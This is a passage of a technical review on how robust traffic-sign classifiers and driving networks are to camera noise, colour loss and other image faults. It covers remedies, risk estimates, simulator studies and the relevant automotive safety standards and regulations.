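Atif and colleagues explain the improvement with LIME, the tool that marks influential image areas. On four Italian signs, the retrained network relied on a few strong features, while the ordinary one used many weak ones. Their 2022 study had given the opposite explanation for AlexNet's robustness, attributing it to features scattered across the sign. Both patterns may be real, but neither alone predicts whether a network will be robust.

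To see how far the benefits transfer, the researchers trained MobileNetV2 on clean Italian signs plus one type of failure, then tested it on every type. The table lists the accuracy gain in the worst setting of each failure, in percentage points. A dash means accuracy did not improve.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Trained with noise | Trained with greyscale | Trained with all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
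| Clean | 96.0% | +0.2 | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| Noise | 31.8% | +35.5 | – | +33.2 |
| Greyscale | 79.0% | +8.6 | +18.1 | +19.2 |
| No colour interpolation | 72.8% | +12.0 | +12.6 | +25.5 |
| Banding | 71.9% | +22.2 | – | +27.3 |
| Dead pixels | 84.9% | – | – | +13.5 |
| Blur | 74.7% | – | – | +22.8 |

Training with noise helped with greyscale images, but neither training with greyscale images nor training with any of the other eleven failures helped with noise. Noise training worked almost as well against banding as training on banding itself, which gained 25.4 points. It did not help with dead pixels, even though these also alter isolated pixels, so developers can't assume that similar-looking faults will respond to the same training. The Italian test set has only 1,159 images, so a gain of 0.2 points is about two images and could easily be chance.

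### Training with altered or missing colour

The retraining results also help to separate two causes of failure on colourless images, lost information and unfamiliar input. On Belgian signs, greyscale conversion lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 59.8%. A network whose training images included greyscale copies reached 98.6% on greyscale signs. If a network trained only on greyscale images would do about as well, lost information accounts for about 1 point of the 40-point drop and unfamiliar input for the other 39. The signs fell into eight broad categories, so the split could differ for a network that has to identify each sign.

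Greyscale copies of training images are easy to make and add no computation when the classifier is in use. But they can't restore a distinction that depends on colour, such as the one between yellow and orange warning signs with the same symbol. When these signs appear in greyscale, a network can at best divide its confidence between the two answers. It can still learn to tell them apart in colour if it treats colour and greyscale images differently.

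Milder colour augmentation randomly shifts the hue or brightness of the channels. According to Rodner and colleagues, VGG19's developers had trained it with colour shifts, and in the bird test it was more robust to severe degradation than AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The three networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the colour shifts contributed.

Random channel dropping sets one colour channel to zero in some of the training images. It prepares a network for the false colours that a missing channel produces, which greyscale copies don't contain. Input dropout removes each value independently, so it has practically no chance of removing all 2,304 green values in a 48 × 48 image at once. The benefit of channel dropping on the road is unknown, because Atif and colleagues did not include dropped channels among the failures they studied and it is uncertain whether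 real cameras lose exactly one channel.

A simpler option is to train and run the network on greyscale images, as Sermanet and LeCun did in 2011. The network then doesn't depend on colour, but it may be about a percentage point less accurate on German signs, and it can't use colour to tell yellow signs from orange ones.

### Updating the normalisation statistics

The averages that batch normalisation stores in training don't fit noisy images, but a developer can replace them with averages from recent images without changing the trained weights. In the earlier example, dividing by 0.17 instead of the stored 0.10 restores the spread that later layers were trained on.

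Re-estimation corrects the scale and any constant offset but not the ratio of signal to noise. After rescaling, the part of the signal that comes from the image has a standard deviation of 0.58 instead of 1, and the rest is noise.

Missing colour can cause a different problem. A filter that compares red with the other two channels outputs zero everywhere on a greyscale image, so the new standard deviation is close to zero. Common software adds 0.00001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the smallest divisor about 0.003. If the stored standard deviation was 0.1, slight differences between the channels, such as those from image compression, now reach the next layer about 30 times as strongly.

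The new averages must also be computed from varied images. At 25 frames a second, a car may record the same sign in 30 successive frames, and averages from those frames reflect the sign as much as the noise. A network that keeps updating itself differs from the version its developers tested. Developers could avoid both problems by computing a fixed set of averages for each camera gain and testing every set before release.

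### Combining several frames

Suppose a classifier gets each frame wrong with probability $p$ and the system takes a majority vote of three. If the errors are independent, the vote fails when two or three frames fail:

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For $p$ = 10% and independent errors, a majority vote over three frames fails in 2.8% of cases: 2.7% with two frames wrong and 0.1% with all three wrong. If a lost colour filter makes the network misread the same signs in every frame, all three votes are wrong together and the failure rate stays at 10%. Real cases lie in between. If the frames are all right or all wrong together half of the time and independent otherwise, the vote fails in 6.4% of cases.

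In their 2022 study, Atif and colleagues used a trained combiner instead of a majority vote. Each frame goes through one or more CNNs, which output a probability for every sign category. A second, simpler classifier then classifies the sign using the probabilities from all three frames. It can give more weight to one confident frame than to two uncertain ones, which a majority vote can't do. On clean images, the best combinations reached 100% accuracy on all three datasets. The table gives their accuracy at the worst noise level and after greyscale conversion, without retraining on corrupted images.

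| Test | One frame, one network | Three frames, one network | Three frames, several networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, noise | 41.9% | 62.3% | 72.8% |
| German signs, greyscale | 86.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Italian signs, noise | 31.7% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| Italian signs, greyscale | 81.2% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Belgian signs, noise | 22.8% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| Belgian signs, greyscale | 59.8% | 64.7% | 66.2% |

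Although every German frame had lost its colour, errors fell from 13.9% to 0.7%, below the 5.3% that a majority vote would have given if errors were independent. This seems to contradict the argument about shared faults, but the network evidently did not misclassify all the colourless frames of a sign, perhaps because the sign looks different as the car approaches.

The combiner may also have scored higher because its test was easier. The published percentages for German signs fit a test of 419 windows, one for each sign, whereas the single-frame score covers all 30 frames per sign, including those where the sign is small and distant. If the windows contained mostly later frames, the combiner had fewer of these to classify. With 419 windows, a score of 99.3% would mean only three errors.

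Combining frames hardly helped on Belgian signs. Different cameras took the three images of each sign at the same moment, so the car gets no closer to the sign from one image to the next. Atif and colleagues altered all three images, but a broken colour filter in a real car would normally affect only one camera. A more realistic test would combine one colourless image with two clean ones.

Three successive frames span 80 milliseconds at 25 frames a second, and a car at 100 km/h travels 2.2 metres in that time. Using them adds little computation if the system stores the probabilities from earlier frames. Running three different networks on every frame takes far more computation, and the table shows only a modest further gain, with a small loss on Italian greyscale signs.

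### Rejecting images that are too degraded

A detector can also check each image first and withhold an answer if the image looks too poor, as Atif and colleagues proposed in both studies. They describe an older design in which a first network classifies the type of degradation and passes the image to a network specialised in that type.

A detector trained to recognise any altered image would reject every frame after the colour filter failed, even though the retrained networks classified at least 98% of greyscale signs correctly. In 2023 the group therefore planned a detector that discards only the images the retrained classifier can't classify correctly. Developers can train it by labelling each image according to whether the classifier got it right.

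Rejecting some inputs makes the remaining answers more reliable but fewer. The cross-check by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, withheld an answer on 5.6% of clean images of German traffic signs and lowered the error rate among the rest from 3.9% to 0.7%.

False alarms become a problem when bad images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is beyond the classifier's ability, and a detector catches 95% of these but also rejects 2% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 images it rejects 95 bad ones and 1,998 good ones, so fewer than one rejection in 20 is justified. If a fault lasts, as when a colour filter is lost, the system can wait until the detector has rejected many frames before raising an alarm, but it cannot do this when noise spoils only a single frame.

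Rodner and colleagues worked on a related question, namely which images a small amount of noise would affect most. They approximate the network near an image by its gradient $F$, which describes how strongly the class score reacts to each pixel value. For independent Gaussian noise, the variance of the score is then

$$V \approx \sigma^2\,\|F\|^2$$

This is the filter formula with the gradient in place of the filter's weights. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient, so the system doesn't have to classify many noisy copies of the image. The approximation works only for weak noise. It also ignores the gap between the top two classes' scores, so a large variance doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer.

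The bird images most sensitive to noise were low in contrast, and the network had often classified the clean versions with high confidence. High confidence on a clean image therefore does not mean that the network will give the same answer once noise is added. The least sensitive images had more varied colours, so noise may do more harm when colour is missing.

### Randomised smoothing

Unlike the measures described so far, randomised smoothing guarantees that the answer will stay the same when the image changes slightly. The system makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise of level σ to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Training with Gaussian noise makes this practical, because the network has to recognise the noisy copies. Jeremy Cohen and others established the method as a provable defence in 2019.

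If the most frequent class has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, the smoothed answer cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $r$ is a Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the earlier bell-curve function Φ. The formula follows from the earlier result that noise causes an error with probability Φ(−$m$/σ) when the decision boundary is flat and at distance $m$. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the error rate is 10% and the boundary is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 away. By the theorem, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the smoothed answer cannot change within that distance for a boundary of any other shape.

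In practice the system has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Even if the network gave all of 100,000 noisy copies the same label, we could conclude only with 99.9% confidence that $p$ exceeds 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. Classifying that many copies of every frame is not feasible in a moving car. With 100 copies the radius is at most 0.37, and each frame still takes a hundred times the computation. The network must also perform well under noise of 64 grey levels, which may reduce its accuracy on clean images.

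The guarantee covers changes in any direction, including those chosen by an attacker, so it covers only very small random faults. In a 48 × 48 colour image, noise with a standard deviation of just one grey level moves the image by about 0.33. A smoothed classifier may handle much stronger random noise, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Colour loss lies much further outside the radius. Turning a single pixel of the red example sign grey moves the image by 0.53. If the red channel of a 48 × 48 image averages 0.4, setting it to zero moves the image by at least

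$$\sqrt{48 \times 48}\times 0.4 = 19.2$$

This is 60 times the radius of 0.32. To cover it with $p$ = 0.9, σ would have to be 15, which is fifteen times the difference between black and white, and no network could recognise a sign under that much noise.

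## What does a test result say about safety on the road?

A classifier that misreads one noisy sign in five could be dangerous in one car and only annoying in another. The risk depends on how often noise occurs, how long it lasts, which signs the network confuses and what the car does with the wrong answer. An accuracy test on single images can show which signs the network confuses if the tester reports errors by class, but it does not measure the other three factors.

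### From an accuracy drop to a risk

Suppose a network misclassifies 0.4% of clean images and 20% of noisy ones. If a share $q$ of all camera frames is noisy, its total error is

$$E = (1-q)\times 0.4\% + q \times 20\%$$

If 1% of frames are noisy, the total error rate is about 0.6%, and a third of the errors come from noisy frames. The table shows how this changes with $q$. The last column assumes that better training has halved the error rate on noisy images.

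| Share of noisy frames | Total error | Errors from noisy frames | Total error after better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.42% | 5% | 0.41% |
| 1% | 0.60% | 34% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 2.36% | 85% | 1.36% |

The same improvement to the network removes almost none of the errors in the first row and over 40% of them in the last. A laboratory test gives both error rates, but $q$ has to come from cars in use and is usually unknown. Ceccarelli and Secci left the risk ratings out of their failure analysis because they lacked such data. A carmaker could estimate $q$ for noise by recording the camera's gain and temperature on ordinary drives, since both indicate how noisy the images are.

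Even a well-measured average can mislead. At 25 frames a second, noise in 1% of frames means 900 noisy frames an hour. If they occur singly, a sign that stays in view for 30 frames will rarely have more than one or two noisy ones, and a system that combines frames can ignore them. If they occur in one block, they last 36 seconds. At 50 km/h the car travels 500 metres in that time, and every frame of every sign along the way is noisy. The same average could also result from a permanent fault in one car in a hundred. That car would misread a fifth of its images until someone repaired it, while the fleet's total error would still be 0.6%.

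The next steps lead from a wrong answer to a wrong action. For speed-limit signs, the number of dangerous actions per hour caused by noise is roughly

$$H = n\,q\,e\,d\,a$$

Here $n$ is the number of signs the car passes per hour, $q$ is now the share it passes in noise, and $e$ is the share of those that it misreads after combining all frames. Of the misread signs, $d$ is the share that are confused dangerously, such as a limit of 30 read as 80, and $a$ is the share of those dangerous errors that the car acts on before the driver or another system corrects them. With the invented values $n = 60$, $q = 1\%$, $e = 20\%$, $d = 5\%$ and $a = 50\%$, $H$ is 0.003, or one dangerous action in 333 hours. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, that would be 300 a day. If we knew only that $q$ lay between 0.1% and 10%, the rate could be anywhere from one in 3,333 hours to one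 in 33 hours.

The value of $a$ depends mostly on the vehicle. A car that only displays the speed limit leaves the driver to notice a mistake, but a car that sets its own speed may accelerate in response to one. The factors are also linked. Camera noise is strongest at night, when drivers see less and are less likely to notice a mistake. Multiplying an $a$ measured in daylight by a $q$ that mostly reflects night driving would therefore understate the risk.

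### Camera failures in a simulated car

Testers can measure some of these later steps by letting the network drive. Ceccarelli and Secci did this in the Carla simulator with an agent that used only a front camera and the car's speed. From each image the agent chose five points for the car to pass through, and a simple controller worked out the steering, throttle and braking. They ran 150 drives with clean images and 150 with each of 17 camera failures. The 2,700 drives totalled about 80 hours in a small town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. A drive failed if the car hit something or took longer than the route would take at an average of 10 km/h.

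The agent had four collisions with clean images. Strong noise was among the five worst failures, along with a black image, heavy blur, condensation and a broken lens, even though the agent had trained with Gaussian noise. The test noise was set to 1. Given the harm it did, this most likely refers to pixel values from 0 to 1, a scale on which it would wipe out most of the picture. The training noise was probably much weaker, so the result doesn't show that noise training is useless.

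Under the milder failures, the agent could usually still avoid a vehicle directly ahead, and most collisions happened in turns. An image can therefore be good enough for avoiding a vehicle ahead but too poor for turning. Some cars stopped for another vehicle and never moved again. This does not add to the collision count, although a car standing still in traffic can also cause an accident. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of safety because it depends on the route. Even with a completely black image, some cars reached their destination on straight roads because nothing was in the way.

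### Do component tests predict how a car drives?

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco compared the two kinds of test on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025). They found 38 types of image alteration in the literature and kept 32, dropping most of those that made the road unrecognisable or the picture unrealistic. They set five strengths for each type by eye, stopping just before they could no longer make out the scene.

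The component test used SegFormer, a vision transformer that labels every pixel by class, such as road or vehicle. It was scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area where prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either covers. In the system test, a small CNN called DAVE-2 controlled a car's steering and throttle in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. It drove ten roads at each of the five strengths, so each percentage in the table is based on 50 drives.

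| Alteration | SegFormer, IoU | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Shot noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Speckle noise | 0.58 | 88% | 100% |
| Greyscale conversion | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |
| Reduced saturation | 0.64 | 52% | 88% |
| Swapped, inverted or averaged colour channels | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
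| Zigzag lines drawn on the image | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Zigzag lines harmed neither the segmentation network SegFormer nor the driving network DAVE-2, and disturbed colour channels harmed both. For noise and missing colour, the two networks' results were nearly opposite. Impulse noise was one of the two most damaging alterations for SegFormer, but DAVE-2 completed almost every drive with it. Greyscale conversion left SegFormer's average score unchanged but caused DAVE-2 to fail a third of its drives in the Udacity simulator. A developer who tested only SegFormer would therefore have worried about noise and ignored missing colour.

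One possible reason is that the program draws new noise for every frame. The steering errors then point left in one frame and right in the next, and the car's inertia evens them out. Removing colour changes every frame in the same way, so a steering error can persist until the car leaves the road. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues used different networks for different tasks at the two levels, and the contrast may mean only that DAVE-2 relied more on colour than SegFormer did. Results also differ between the two simulators, by 58 percentage points for disturbed colour channels. The researchers attribute this to how the simulated cars move.

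The share of completed drives also doesn't show how the car's driving changed. With shot noise, DAVE-2 finished every drive in Udacity, but in 50 seconds instead of the usual 97, evidently because the noise made it use more throttle. On a public road, that could mean driving at twice the intended speed, and a test of lane keeping would still count it as a success. With Gaussian noise, even among completed drives, the measure of unsteady lane keeping rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

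In *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*, Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) tested the same network on recorded images and in live driving, which avoided the problem of comparing different networks. The network steered a model car between lane markings in a laboratory. The researchers first recorded images from a drive without faults, altered them and measured how much the steering commands changed. Then they altered the images while the car was moving and measured how far it strayed from its normal path. For each type of test, they divided all results by the largest, so the worst fault scores 1.

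Here too, the faults ranked differently in driving than on recorded images. Slight colour fringes, which a lens produces and the ISP normally corrects, scored 0.99 on recorded images but only 0.17 in driving, the lowest score of all 15 combinations of fault and strength. Medium speckle noise scored 0.78 on recorded images and was the worst fault in driving. Feedback could explain such differences. When a car drifts left, its camera views the lane from a new angle and the network can correct its mistake, whereas recorded images stay the same whatever the network does.

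The driving results are too uncertain to rank the faults. Each comes from a single run of about six seconds, and the car's position was estimated from motion sensors whose errors grow with time. Extreme speckle noise scored 0.62 in driving, a lower score than medium speckle noise received, which is hard to explain except as measurement error or chance.

A vehicle with several kinds of sensor may cope better than one that relies on a camera, but extra sensors don't guarantee safety. Matos (2025), in *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, switched off sensors or added severe noise to them in Carla, using the open-source driving software Autoware. Single faults in the laser scanner and the gyroscope led to collisions. The vehicle tolerated other faults better because it had redundant sensors and combined their data. Matos did not test camera faults, so the experiment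 doesn't show how well Autoware would compensate for a noisy or colourless image.

### From missed objects to limits in the factory

A camera maker can also use such tests to find out how good a camera must be for the network to work. *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving* (Augustine, Schwab and colleagues, 2024) does this for blemishes, the dark spots that dust on an image sensor leaves in every picture. Several of the researchers work for the camera maker Valeo, which needs a limit that keeps it from selling bad cameras without making it scrap good ones.

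Researchers trained the object detector YOLOv5 on street scenes and added artificial blemishes to the test images. In a worst-case test, they put a blemish on every object. Blemishes up to 10 pixels wide made no noticeable difference, but blemishes 50 pixels wide with 90% darkening raised the share of missed objects by 12.8 percentage points. The detector already missed 31% of cars in clean images. For objects that filled a large part of the image, which are usually the closest, even the largest and darkest blemishes raised the share missed by no more than 1 percentage point.

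From this test Augustine and colleagues derived a limit of 20 pixels in width. The permitted darkening at that width was 10% when they judged by missed objects, and 30% when they judged by average precision. They then calculated how likely the worst case was. A randomly placed blemish had an 11.3% chance of landing on an object, and an average image contained about 19 objects, so the chance of covering all of them at once was about

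$$0.113^{19} \approx 10^{-18}$$

The limits are therefore very cautious. When the researchers instead scattered blemishes at random over 1% of the image, the share of missed objects rose by at most 1.2%. To estimate a realistic risk, they propose multiplying three factors: the probability that a blemish appears on an object, the probability that the object belongs to a certain size group, and the severity, which is higher for close objects. They note that the probability of a blemish on the sensor has to come from production data, so this calculation has the same gap as the one for noise. Manufacturers can fill this gap more easily than researchers because they inspect every camera.

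The method would also work for noise. If a sign classifier loses one percentage point of accuracy at σ = 0.04, or 10 grey levels, and the carmaker accepts no greater loss, the factory could reject every camera whose finished images have more noise than that. The limit would have to specify the light, gain and temperature, because all three affect the noise. For colour, the factory could photograph a chart of sign colours and require a minimum difference between red and blue, or between yellow and orange.

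### Does artificial corruption predict natural change?

Nearly all the tests described so far add artificial corruption to photographs taken in good conditions. A network that does well on these tests may still fail on photographs that differ from its training images in ways the tests did not simulate.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined this with 204 ImageNet models. They compared results on artificially altered images with results on unaltered photographs from other sources. One of these sources was ImageNetV2, a new test set that Benjamin Recht, one of the paper's authors, and others had collected in the same way as the original. Every model does worse on it, but models that score higher on the original set also score higher on the new one, in a very regular pattern. Taori and colleagues therefore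 count a model as robust only if it beats that pattern:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the original images and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new ones. The function β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same $\text{acc}_1$ reach on the new images. If models with 76% accuracy on the original images usually reach 64% on the new ones, one that reaches 66% has a ρ of 2 percentage points.

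Measured this way, robustness to image corruptions barely predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so one explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Several models were much more robust than expected on corrupted images but no better than expected on ImageNetV2's new photographs. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several kinds of natural change, and it did not always help. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6% to 7.5%.

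The low correlation between ImageNet-C scores and robustness to natural changes is a strong argument against treating those scores as a measure of general reliability. It is weaker evidence against a noise test for a vehicle, because the natural changes in the study concern what the photographs show and how people collected them, and none isolates sensor noise. The correlation was also calculated from an average over many corruptions. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better, although training on those corruptions didn't produce it. The models in the study date from 2020 or earlier.

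A later study of driving scenes reached a more favourable result. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation networks that had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at level 3 and compared the scores with those on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. The correlation between the two averages was 0.76. For individual conditions it varied widely:

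| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real condition it represents. The low value for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

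The two studies conflict less than their correlations suggest. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores. A network that is better in general will score higher on both artificial and real images, which is enough to produce a correlation. Taori and colleagues removed this effect before comparing. Artificial corruptions seem to rank networks fairly well, so a developer can use raw scores to choose the best of several networks, but they provide much less evidence about whether a particular training method will help in real fog. Neither study includes real images selected for their sensor noise. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison by Pais and colleagues, in which a person detector responded to physically simulated noise much as it did to real low-light images.

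Researchers can also check whether artificial corruptions are useful by retraining a network on them. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 further on their altered images and tested it on 15 new roads in simulated weather. Failures fell from eight to three in rain and from twelve to six in fog. Some of this improvement probably came from the additional roads in the training data, because failures in good weather also fell, from five to three. The altered images included artificial fog and snow, and the test weather was also simulated, so this is weak evidence about real roads. The largest gain in the paper, from 5% to 85% of drives completed under a dark sky, is probably a misprint, because the paper lists seven failures before retraining, which would mean the network completed about half its drives.

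Artificial tests are still useful for finding specific faults. With labelled images, a tester can find out in an afternoon that a network labels every eye closed when the image is slightly grainy, or can't recognise a blue sign without colour. To find the same fault on the road, the tester would have to wait for a noisy camera and a suitable sign, then have someone label the recordings. Because the clean and corrupted copies differ only in the corruption, the tester also knows what caused the error. Taori and colleagues warn against using their results as a reason to stop research on corruptions. A failed test is more informative than a passed one because it shows a definite weakness, provided that the corruption is realistic, while a pass covers only the corruptions in the test.

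### What standards and law require

The safety standard that applies to a bad image depends on the cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as an image signal processor whose noise reduction has failed. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. At the strictest level, the target for random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal is fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation. This target applies to hardware failures per hour, so developers can't use a classifier's error rate per image to check whether they meet it.

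ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. A sensor that produces grainy images in low light is working as designed, so a sign misread because of the grain falls under this standard. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger such errors, including conditions they didn't foresee, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 and deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including the choice and checking of training and test data. The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks in any field. Under the draft of part 3, developers are expected to justify their own robustness threshold.

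Standards become binding mainly through contracts and courts, whereas a carmaker can't sell a car without type approval. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to detect environmental conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and to respond, such as by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The manufacturer describes its strategy, which is assessed during type approval. A dark road that makes the camera image noisy could be such a condition, but the manufacturer decides how the system recognises it.

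The EU requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or helps them slow down. The system can get the limit from a camera that reads signs, a map, or both. For approval, it must show the correct limit over a minimum share of the distance in a road test. The test measures the whole system, so a good map can hide a classifier's errors on noisy images of signs. The driver can override the system, which lowers the risk from a wrong reading.

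The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including robustness against errors and faults. These requirements apply to type-approved vehicles only indirectly. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes new detailed rules on AI safety components under the vehicle approval laws.

None of these standards and laws sets a maximum noise level for camera images or a permitted loss of accuracy when colour is missing. Developers have to set both limits themselves. To justify these limits in terms of risk, they need to know how often noise and colour loss occur on the road.
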